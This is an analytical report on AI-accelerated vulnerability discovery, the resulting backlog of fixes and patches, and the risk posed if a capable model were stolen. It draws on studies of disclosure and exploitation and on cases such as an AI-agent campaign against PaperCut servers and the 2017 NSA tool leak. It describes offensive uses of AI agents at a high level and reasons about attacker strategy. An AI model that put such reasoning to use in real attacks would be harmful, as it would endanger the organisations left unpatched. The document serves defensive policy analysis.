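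Timing explains only part of the shortfall in fixes. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the reports made by then would still have had no known fix more than five months later, past the 90-day deadline. Some of the 967 were no doubt false alarms, duplicates or flaws that maintainers had decided not to fix, because 1,129 of the May reports had not gone through the outside check. Unanswered reports also explain only part of it, since maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November.

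In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why this differs from the count of 629. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck itself has found 442 flaws with public CVE numbers that credit Anthropic, and vendors usually publish a CVE number at about the time they release a fix.

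The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in under two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase means that some maintainers received the same flaw more than once, which added to their work. VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while they waited, but the count doesn't include outsiders' discoveries.

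### Volunteers and firms

The reports create work for the people who receive them. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five findings that Anthropic had called confirmed and ended up with one low-severity flaw, according to Cornelißen. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 he had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a verdict.

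This figure is not directly comparable with the 94% of findings that outside firms confirmed as real. The firms counted a mistake in the code as real even if the maintainer considered it harmless, and their figure covers only the findings they reviewed. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a scanner for projects that volunteer for it. Their maintainers get the model's reports without that review, which removes the queue at Anthropic but moves the checking to the maintainers.

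Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This saves them the effort of handling the reports privately, but attackers can read about each flaw at the same time as the people who will fix it. That is probably a sensible trade for a single minor flaw, but it looks worse if attackers can chain several together, as Astra did in OpenAI's test of a hardened operating system. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames similar backlogs for the closure of bug-reporting programmes at curl and at HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others.

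More checking before a report goes out seems to help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Cornelißen's group reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, after checking each one and attaching a way to reproduce it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with Anthropic's 12%. But the group chose its own projects and handled few enough flaws to check each one carefully. Somebody still has to do the checking, and a finder who does it properly will report fewer flaws.

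Firms that fix their own code are much faster. They don't need to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real, and they can order paid staff to drop other work. Mozilla's 423 fixes in April were the clearest case. In May, Anthropic said that the security firm Palo Alto Networks had included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release, and that the database company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Companies fixed the 2,100 flaws they found in their own code with a public Claude model at a rate of about 100 a day, while open-source maintainers fixed about three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how serious the companies' flaws were or how many companies took part.

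Differences in how long fixes take affect which flaws someone with a stolen model should look for. Flaws in Firefox or a large vendor's firewall may last only weeks after defenders find them. A known flaw may remain for a year in a small library with one unpaid maintainer, and large vendors build such libraries into their own products.

### From fix to installation

When vendors fix more flaws, system owners have more updates to install. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Microsoft broke its own record for the number of fixes in three consecutive monthly releases, and that its October release covered more than 1,400 flaws.

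Owners were already falling behind before this surge. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has listed as used by attackers. In 2025 the organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. Blizine (2026) reports that they fixed another 58% on only some machines and left 16% alone.

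The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations completely fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, so 43 days is presumably the median for those and can't be the time they took to fix half of all the flaws.

Some of the decline may be due to a heavier load, because the median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to deal with, up from 11. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) supports this reading, describing defenders as working harder than ever and still losing ground. Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed more than a billion repair records to Verizon's work over four years.

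Poireault reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found longer delays, with a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers had used and 107 days for the rest. Moody's counted from the day a flaw became public, while Verizon counted from the day the organisation detected it, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Owners patch faster when they know that attackers are using a flaw, but only by about three weeks in the Moody's data.

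Official deadlines are much shorter. When CISA set up the catalogue in November 2021, it gave US federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix newly discovered flaws it added. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies that organisations take basic precautions, has also set a 14-day limit for installing fixes to serious flaws. Verizon's median is three times as long, and the Moody's median for the same kind of flaw is six times as long. CISA's deadline doesn't bind private companies, and Cyber Essentials is voluntary for most organisations. In a 2025 UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

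All of these installation times predate Mythos Preview. The period Verizon studied ended in October 2025, and Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Public figures don't yet show whether owners have since sped up out of fear or slowed down because there were more patches to install.

### Why a quick median can leave a long tail

A median patch time tells us little about the slower half of machines. The simplest way to estimate how long they take is to treat the median as a half-life, assuming that owners update half of the remaining machines in each period. With a half-life of 43 days, about 0.3% of machines would still be unpatched after a year. With the Moody's medians, the figures would be 5.5% for flaws that attackers had used and 9.4% for the others.

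Real machines don't share one half-life, and this makes the tail much longer. Suppose a million machines run a flawed program when its fix comes out, and that they fall into three groups:

- 800,000 update automatically or have attentive owners, with a half-life of 20 days.
- 150,000 have slow owners, with a half-life of 180 days.
- 50,000 never get the update.

After t days, the number still open is:

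open machines = 800,000 × 2^(−t/20) + 150,000 × 2^(−t/180) + 50,000

| Time since the fix | Attentive owners | Slow owners | Never updated | Total still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 800,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 27 days | 314,000 | 135,000 | 50,000 | 499,000 |
| 90 days | 35,000 | 106,000 | 50,000 | 191,000 |
| 1 year | 3 | 37,000 | 50,000 | 87,000 |
| 2 years | 0 | 9,000 | 50,000 | 59,000 |

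The median time to patch is 27 days, which compares well with the figures from Verizon and Moody's. But 87,000 machines in the mixed population are still unpatched after a year, whereas fewer than a hundred would be if every machine had a half-life of 27 days.

If the attentive owners patched twice as fast, the median patching time would fall to about 14 days, which would meet the official deadlines, but 87,000 machines would still be unpatched after a year. A government that judged its policy by the median would consider it a great success and overlook the machines most likely to stay unpatched.

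The same problem arises inside a single organisation, which is why Verizon's figure of 58% for partly fixed flaws is worrying. If each of 100 machines at a company has an independent 1% chance of having missed an update, the chance that at least one is still vulnerable is 63%, and an attacker may need only one to get in.

Attackers exploit systems that remain unpatched long after a flaw becomes public. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, calculated that CISA confirmed attacks on 47% of the flaws in its catalogue more than a year after those flaws became public, although some of the attacks may have begun well before CISA listed the flaws.

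The earlier example of 1,000 flaws counted each flaw as closed once maintainers had fixed it, so it understates how long attackers in general can use one. It better estimates how long someone who steals the model has an advantage over other attackers, because flaws that have been fixed but remain unpatched on running systems are mostly public.

### Who is in the tail

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call the slowest owners "trailing-edge organizations", companies that depend on old software, understaff their security teams and struggle to install patches promptly. Their neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because there were too few skilled attackers to reach most vulnerable companies, and most companies that skimped on security never suffered for it. Murphy and Stone expect the gamble to fail as AI makes each additional attack cheap.

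Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack about two months before the attack began, but WannaCry still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion. The NSA had known about the flaw, and possibly used it, when it was a zero-day. By the time of the attack, the flaw was an n-day, and the damage depended on who had installed the fix.

Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, lost data on about 148 million Americans through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. The maintainers announced the flaw on 6 March 2017. The US government alerted Equifax, which started patching immediately, and within days it thought it had finished. But it had missed one old web application, which attackers used to get in on 13 May. Equifax didn't notice them for 76 days.

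Equifax was therefore fast by most measures and still lost the data. It relied on employees to know which software ran where, and nobody remembered this copy. An audit years earlier had recommended a proper inventory and automatic patching tools, but Equifax had not adopted them. A company in this position can't solve the problem by patching faster, because it doesn't know which machines still need the update.

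Equifax also had a security department and regular audits, so the slowest organizations to patch aren't all small firms. Murphy and Stone's evidence shows how such failures happen better than it shows how common they are, because it comes from two famous disasters and from surveys in which companies describe themselves.

Some equipment stays vulnerable even when its owner is careful. A factory or power station may be able to update a controller only during a planned shutdown, and a faulty update could stop production or damage machinery. The maker of a medical scanner may need to test a new library with the whole device before releasing it. Anthropic has recognised that such owners need separate help. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the company recruited 11 firms in October for a programme that brings Claude to defenders of industrial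 systems.

Products that their makers no longer support are worse off, because no fix will ever come out. A flaw found this year will still be there in five years if the product is still in use. These products are the clearest exception to the argument that a stolen model is most useful during a limited window, since someone who steals the model late can find their flaws as easily as someone who steals it early. But by then the thief could probably find the same flaws with a free model.

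### What would shorten the delay

Automatic updates are the most direct remedy, because they move machines out of the slow group. In the example above, switching 100,000 of the slow owners' machines to automatic updates would leave about 62,000 machines open after a year instead of 87,000. If the attentive owners patched twice as fast instead, the number would still be close to 87,000.

But a bad update also arrives everywhere at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Vendors can limit the damage by updating a small share of machines first and watching for problems, but each day they wait gives attackers another day to study the fix. Hospitals and factories have more reason than browser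 users to want a long trial.

AI-written patches would help at the vendor's end. Pesoli and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much. In their model, the cost of a fix that a maintainer accepts is:

cost per accepted fix = (searching + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ genuine flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities at $10 each, half of them are genuine, and skilled people cost $100 an hour. Checking each candidate takes two hours. For each genuine flaw, preparing and testing a fix takes five hours, and a maintainer spends another three reviewing and releasing it. The total is $1,220 per accepted fix. Making the search free would save only $20. If the search still cost $10 per candidate but a model prepared and tested the fixes for free, the total would fall to $720, of which $700 would pay for people to check the candidates and to review and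 release the fixes.

These prices are invented, but they illustrate why faster searching has led to so few extra fixes. They also suggest that AI-written patches would help a good deal, but that the bottleneck would remain as long as a person has to approve each one. Anthropic requires such approval in a scanning scheme it announced in August, according to TNW (2026). The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to fix existing flaws and partly to automate the work in a way other projects can copy.

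Dropping human review would speed up fixes but would be dangerous. A patch can stop one attack and leave a variant open, as the first Log4j fix did, or it can break something that other software depends on. Tired reviewers create a milder form of the same risk, because a maintainer who receives fifty plausible patches a week may start approving them after a glance.

Owners can restrict what connects to machines that nobody can patch. In May, Anthropic advised network defenders to use secure default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs, because these measures don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. They are particularly useful against a stolen model, because a patch closes only a flaw that the vendor knows about, while a controller that no outsider can reach is also protected from remote attack through flaws that only the thief has found.

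A machine has to stay isolated for as long as it is in use, though people often need to connect to it. Engineers want remote access for repairs, managers want live production figures, and each exception gives an attacker another possible route. Even experts make mistakes, such as the router misconfiguration that helped the models attack AISI's Zero Energy network. If an owner ignores an old controller's flaws because it is isolated, the controller may have no other protection when someone makes a similar mistake.

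## Do attackers turn new flaws into break-ins at scale?

Attackers leave most flaws alone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) records attacks on only about 1.6% of the roughly 103,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. If attackers already have more flaws than they can use, someone who steals a model and uses it to find several hundred more may do little extra damage. But attackers may have ignored many flaws because exploiting them took too much skilled work, which a good model can do for them.

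### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, treated the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a natural experiment. He used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same months, so anything that affected both equally cancels out. One group was the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May. The other was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic had barred from all its models since September 2025. Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, but the nine available had only ten recorded flaws in the period, so the results mainly reflect the comparison with Chinese firms.

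After the launch, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. They had averaged 29 a month each, so this was about 36 more a month per firm. The rise began in March, when partners were already using the model, and Mosk found no such effect in the same months a year earlier. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra findings weren't trivial. The average firm published 32 flaws a month that its own staff had found, up from four. These seem to be new discoveries rather than old reports released in bulk, because the median time between reserving a public number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

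The size of the increase depends on the comparison. It was only about 40% when measured against 26 large firms outside China. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months with the largest rises. The Chinese firms are much smaller than the American ones and follow stricter disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules had changed around the launch.

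The extra discoveries did not visibly slow repair. Mosk examined flaws reported to vendors by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings. Relative to other vendors, firms with access fixed these about as quickly as before, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package free software for users, still shipped fixes for the 13 firms' flaws after a median of one day. But both measures leave out flaws that have been found but not yet made public. The 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in about the first month. Mosk therefore thinks repair may still be the bottleneck for unannounced flaws.

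Outside researchers, who had no access to the model, seem to have moved to other software after its launch. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. If the move is real, these researchers are doing more to search products the model hadn't reached, which would otherwise be the least searched software available to someone who stole it.

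To see whether attackers used the flaws, Mosk turned to the catalogues kept by CISA and VulnCheck.

| Share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers used | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
| Within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
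| Within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |

The share of new flaws that attackers use fell mostly because the firms published more flaws, so the drop is little evidence that defenders are winning. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 377 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If the firms publish 470 more a month and attackers still use 6.5, the share drops to 0.8%. This is roughly what happened, since Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers used. A flaw that a firm finds by scanning its own code is also unlikely to be one that attackers are already using, whereas firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody detected an attack.

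Public exploit code for the 13 firms' flaws grew by about two thirds, and a widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Attackers therefore had more to work with, but attacks did not visibly increase. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws.

The evidence is thin in places. Attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 at the firms with access, and Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive, not established. The counts can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate change in either direction. The catalogues also date an attack from the first public report, which for the exploited Chinese flaws came a median of 175 days after the flaw was published.

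Mosk's data show when vendors release fixes but not when owners install them. Many owners take months, so attackers could still use the extra flaws after the study's three-month limit. A more basic limitation for the question of theft is that the study covers a period when defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had no known access to it. Someone with a stolen copy would mostly look for unpublished flaws, which would enter Mosk's data only after somebody noticed an attack. The results are decent evidence that publishing more fixed flaws doesn't immediately help attackers, but they are little evidence of what a thief would do.

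### More exploitation across all software

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, looked at software as a whole. Its report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers had used, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by two thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's figure for the growth as almost 100%, presumably because Google compared against a different part of 2025.

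Google attributes the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have a model compare a patch with the old code than to have it find a new flaw. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, which makes the patches worth reading for attackers.

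Google and Mosk can both be right, because exploitation may have held steady at 13 firms with an excellent model and large security teams while it rose elsewhere. None of the 13 made the print-management, website and hosting software that attackers hit in some of the year's best-known incidents.

Neither source has a complete count. Mosk's catalogues contain about 60 exploited flaws for each month up to March 2026, several times Google's number, because the catalogues and Google draw on different evidence. In its report on zero-days in 2025, Google acknowledged its data may not reflect all exploitation and that the numbers can change as past incidents are discovered.

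A stolen model's main advantage over a free one would be in finding zero-days, and Google saw no flood of those. We would expect that if attackers lack a top model, so it doesn't show how many zero-days they would use if they had one. In May 2026, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but their own errors probably got in the way, and the flaw now has a patch.

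### From disclosure to first attack

People often measure attackers' speed by the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack on it, but a few extreme cases can skew this average. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put it at five days for 2023 after removing 15 outliers. The security company ProjectDiscovery points out that it was 47 days with the outliers included. The averages for 2024 and 2025 were negative because attackers had used some flaws long before anyone disclosed them. For example, if attackers first use nine flaws 20 days after disclosure and a tenth 250 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though users had 20 days to patch nine of the ten flaws.

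Zero-days are better counted separately. Before the launch, attackers had used 57% of the exploited flaws at Mosk's 13 firms by the day each was published. For most other vendors the share was 41%, and the median flaw had its first reported attack 17 days after publication. Mosk can't yet tell whether AI has shortened the wait at the 13 firms, because since the launch only five of their flaws were first attacked in the 90 days after disclosure.

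Attacks on a single flaw can start quietly and then become widespread. webhosting.today (2026) reports that one hosting company saw attempts against cPanel, a control panel for web servers, from 23 February 2026, about 64 days before the public advisory. Criminals joined in quickly once the flaw was public, and The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of more than 2,000 internet addresses taking part in automated attacks by May.

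### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began a campaign run largely by AI agents. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through decoy systems, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

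The attacker set up an empty workspace on the afternoon of 31 August, broke into a real server in Australia just under four hours later, and controlled that victim's whole network a little over two hours after that. The next morning, hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had reached at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half the servers were in education, probably because so many of PaperCut's customers are. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files recovered from the campaign, also gives 31 August as the starting date.

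The agents used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, run through Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents, so the attacker didn't need a stolen model or one of the best American ones. Moses, of Amazon, describes an earlier campaign of similar size, in which a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

Getting in was much more common than taking over:

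| How far the attacker got | Servers |
|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 |
| Collected login details | 280 |
| Collected deeper system or network secrets | 147 |
| Gained control of the whole network | 12 |

When the attacker tried to gain full control and succeeded, it took between five and 144 minutes. At some victims, the attacker did nothing for days before trying. It isn't clear whether the other networks' defenses held or the attacker hadn't yet tried to take them over, though a web firewall stopped the attack in at least one case. GreyNoise doesn't know what the access was for, but the attacker may have meant to pass it to other criminals.

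The campaign supports the view that stealing a model would add little to what attackers can already do, since a cheap model and a four-day-old patch were enough for hundreds of break-ins. But the attacker could reach only owners who hadn't yet installed the patch. A thief whose stolen model finds new flaws could run the same kind of campaign before any patch exists, exposing even owners who install patches immediately.

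### The PHP attacks

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it seems ideal for mass attacks. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Moses reported that on 17 October, four days before the disclosure, one of Amazon's decoys had recorded an attempt to exploit them.

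*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects accounts of the episode and quotes Amazon's analysis at more length. The attempt came from an anonymised address, and Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker knew about the flaws. More attempts, apparently by several attackers, followed on 21 October, starting 12 hours before the scheduled release. Amazon didn't name any AI model and wasn't sure that any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

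Even a company with decoys all over the world may see an early attack and be unable to tell whether the attacker used a stolen model. The attacker might have heard about the flaws from someone who knew the secret, or found them independently, with or without a model. A thief with a stolen model could have left the same trace.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, puts the attempts in the millions. Known successes were far fewer. Decoys run by a researcher at the AI company Perplexity confirmed that the attack could work, but mass exploitation remained elusive afterwards, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Tsai links to one explanation, which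 is that the attack works on a quiet test machine but usually fails on a busy website.

The security firm Dream uncovered what seemed to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries. There were millions of attempts but a few dozen known victims, which is a good reason not to treat attempts as break-ins.

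The number may also be low because few attackers had a good exploit. Wiz, another security firm, found no public exploit that worked against targets in general, but said some partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets. If a strong model can produce such an exploit and weaker ones can't, someone who stole the strong model could break into many targets through a flaw that other attackers mostly fail to exploit.

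### The 2017 leak of NSA tools

The closest precedent for the theft of a cyber capability is the leak of the NSA's hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools, including EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
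| 12 May | WannaCry begins | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins | 105 |

Microsoft reportedly had a month's lead because the NSA had warned it, which was enough time to write a patch but not for everyone to install it. The US and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia's military. NotPetya began in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so it reached some machines that already had the patch.

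The same tools seem to have done less visible damage when they were used quietly. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that an espionage group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. The group may have rebuilt them after seeing them in an attack. Its known victims were a few chosen organisations, whereas two worldwide outbreaks followed within 11 weeks of the leak.

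The case resembles the theft of a model in several ways. An organisation built something at great expense, others got it for almost nothing, and the owner could not take it back. The harm also depended on how quickly users patched.

But the Shadow Brokers had a fixed set of exploits. Once an owner had installed the March patch, EternalBlue no longer worked on that machine, and the leaked files offered no way to find a replacement. A thief with a stolen model could use it to look for another flaw in Windows or in a different product. It would also be harder to warn vendors, because the NSA could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix, but an AI developer wouldn't know which flaws the thief would find.

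In other respects a stolen model is less useful to a thief than the leaked exploits were. The exploits were nearly ready to use, and WannaCry appeared 28 days after their publication. A thief has to set up a model and run a search before it produces anything. Defenders can also search with the same model, whereas having EternalBlue helped a hospital find its unpatched machines only if its staff knew how to scan for them.

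### What holds attackers back

Attackers still need human labour, and the PaperCut agents gained access to systems faster than their operator followed up. AI is reducing this need. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November criminals ran campaigns with agents built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security. These agents also exposed their operators by sending Amazon's decoys requests that contained working memory from other attacks, a mistake a careful human would be less likely to make.

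Many vulnerable systems also aren't worth attacking. A print server at a small school may hold nothing a spy wants and give no access to anyone who can pay a large ransom. The extra flaws that a stolen model finds are valuable only if they let an attacker reach better targets than they already can.

Detection is a greater danger to an attacker who relies on a secret flaw. Suppose each victim has a 1% chance of noticing the attack and exposing the flaw. An attacker who uses it on ten targets has about a 90% chance of keeping it secret, but one who uses it on 440, the number reached in the PaperCut campaign, has about a 1% chance. Exposure matters less to an attacker who can reach all 440 in two days, before the vendor can respond. Automation therefore makes the risk of exposure less of a deterrent to attackers who want quick results, but not to those who want lasting access.

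Retaliation has been slow and mostly legal or economic. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, and in 2020 they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya. Criminals worry more about the police where they live, so Russian-speaking groups often spare Russia and its neighbours. The PaperCut attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 servers in eight of those countries, including one server in China. An agency that used such agents might attack an ally by accident.

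### Spies and criminals

A criminal who steals or buys a model wants money soon. Hitting more victims brings in more ransoms, and the criminal loses little if a flaw is exposed after a successful campaign. The criminal would therefore use the flaws widely and quickly, which would do the most visible harm while flaws are being found faster than they are patched.

An intelligence agency usually wants to get into a few particular targets and stay there. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, it still has a reason to use perishable flaws early, but it can use them against ten networks instead of ten thousand. It may not need a new flaw at all. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a Russian state campaign that came to rely less on exploits and more on badly configured devices, which gave the group the same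 access with fewer resources and less risk of exposure.

Other agencies still find zero-days worth using. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes an advanced group that knew of several undisclosed flaws in products that companies use to manage logins and network access. CyberScoop reports that the likely aim was long-term access for espionage. A stolen model could supply such a group with new flaws as vendors patched the old ones.

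Some states don't fit this pattern. North Korea's hackers steal money, so their incentives are close to a criminal's, and the hackers behind NotPetya wanted destruction. A normally cautious state might also accept exposure during a war.

Most states capable of stealing a well-protected model would probably use it first for espionage. Mass attacks become more likely if the stolen copy then leaks to criminals, as the NSA's hacking tools did, before open-weight models become as capable.
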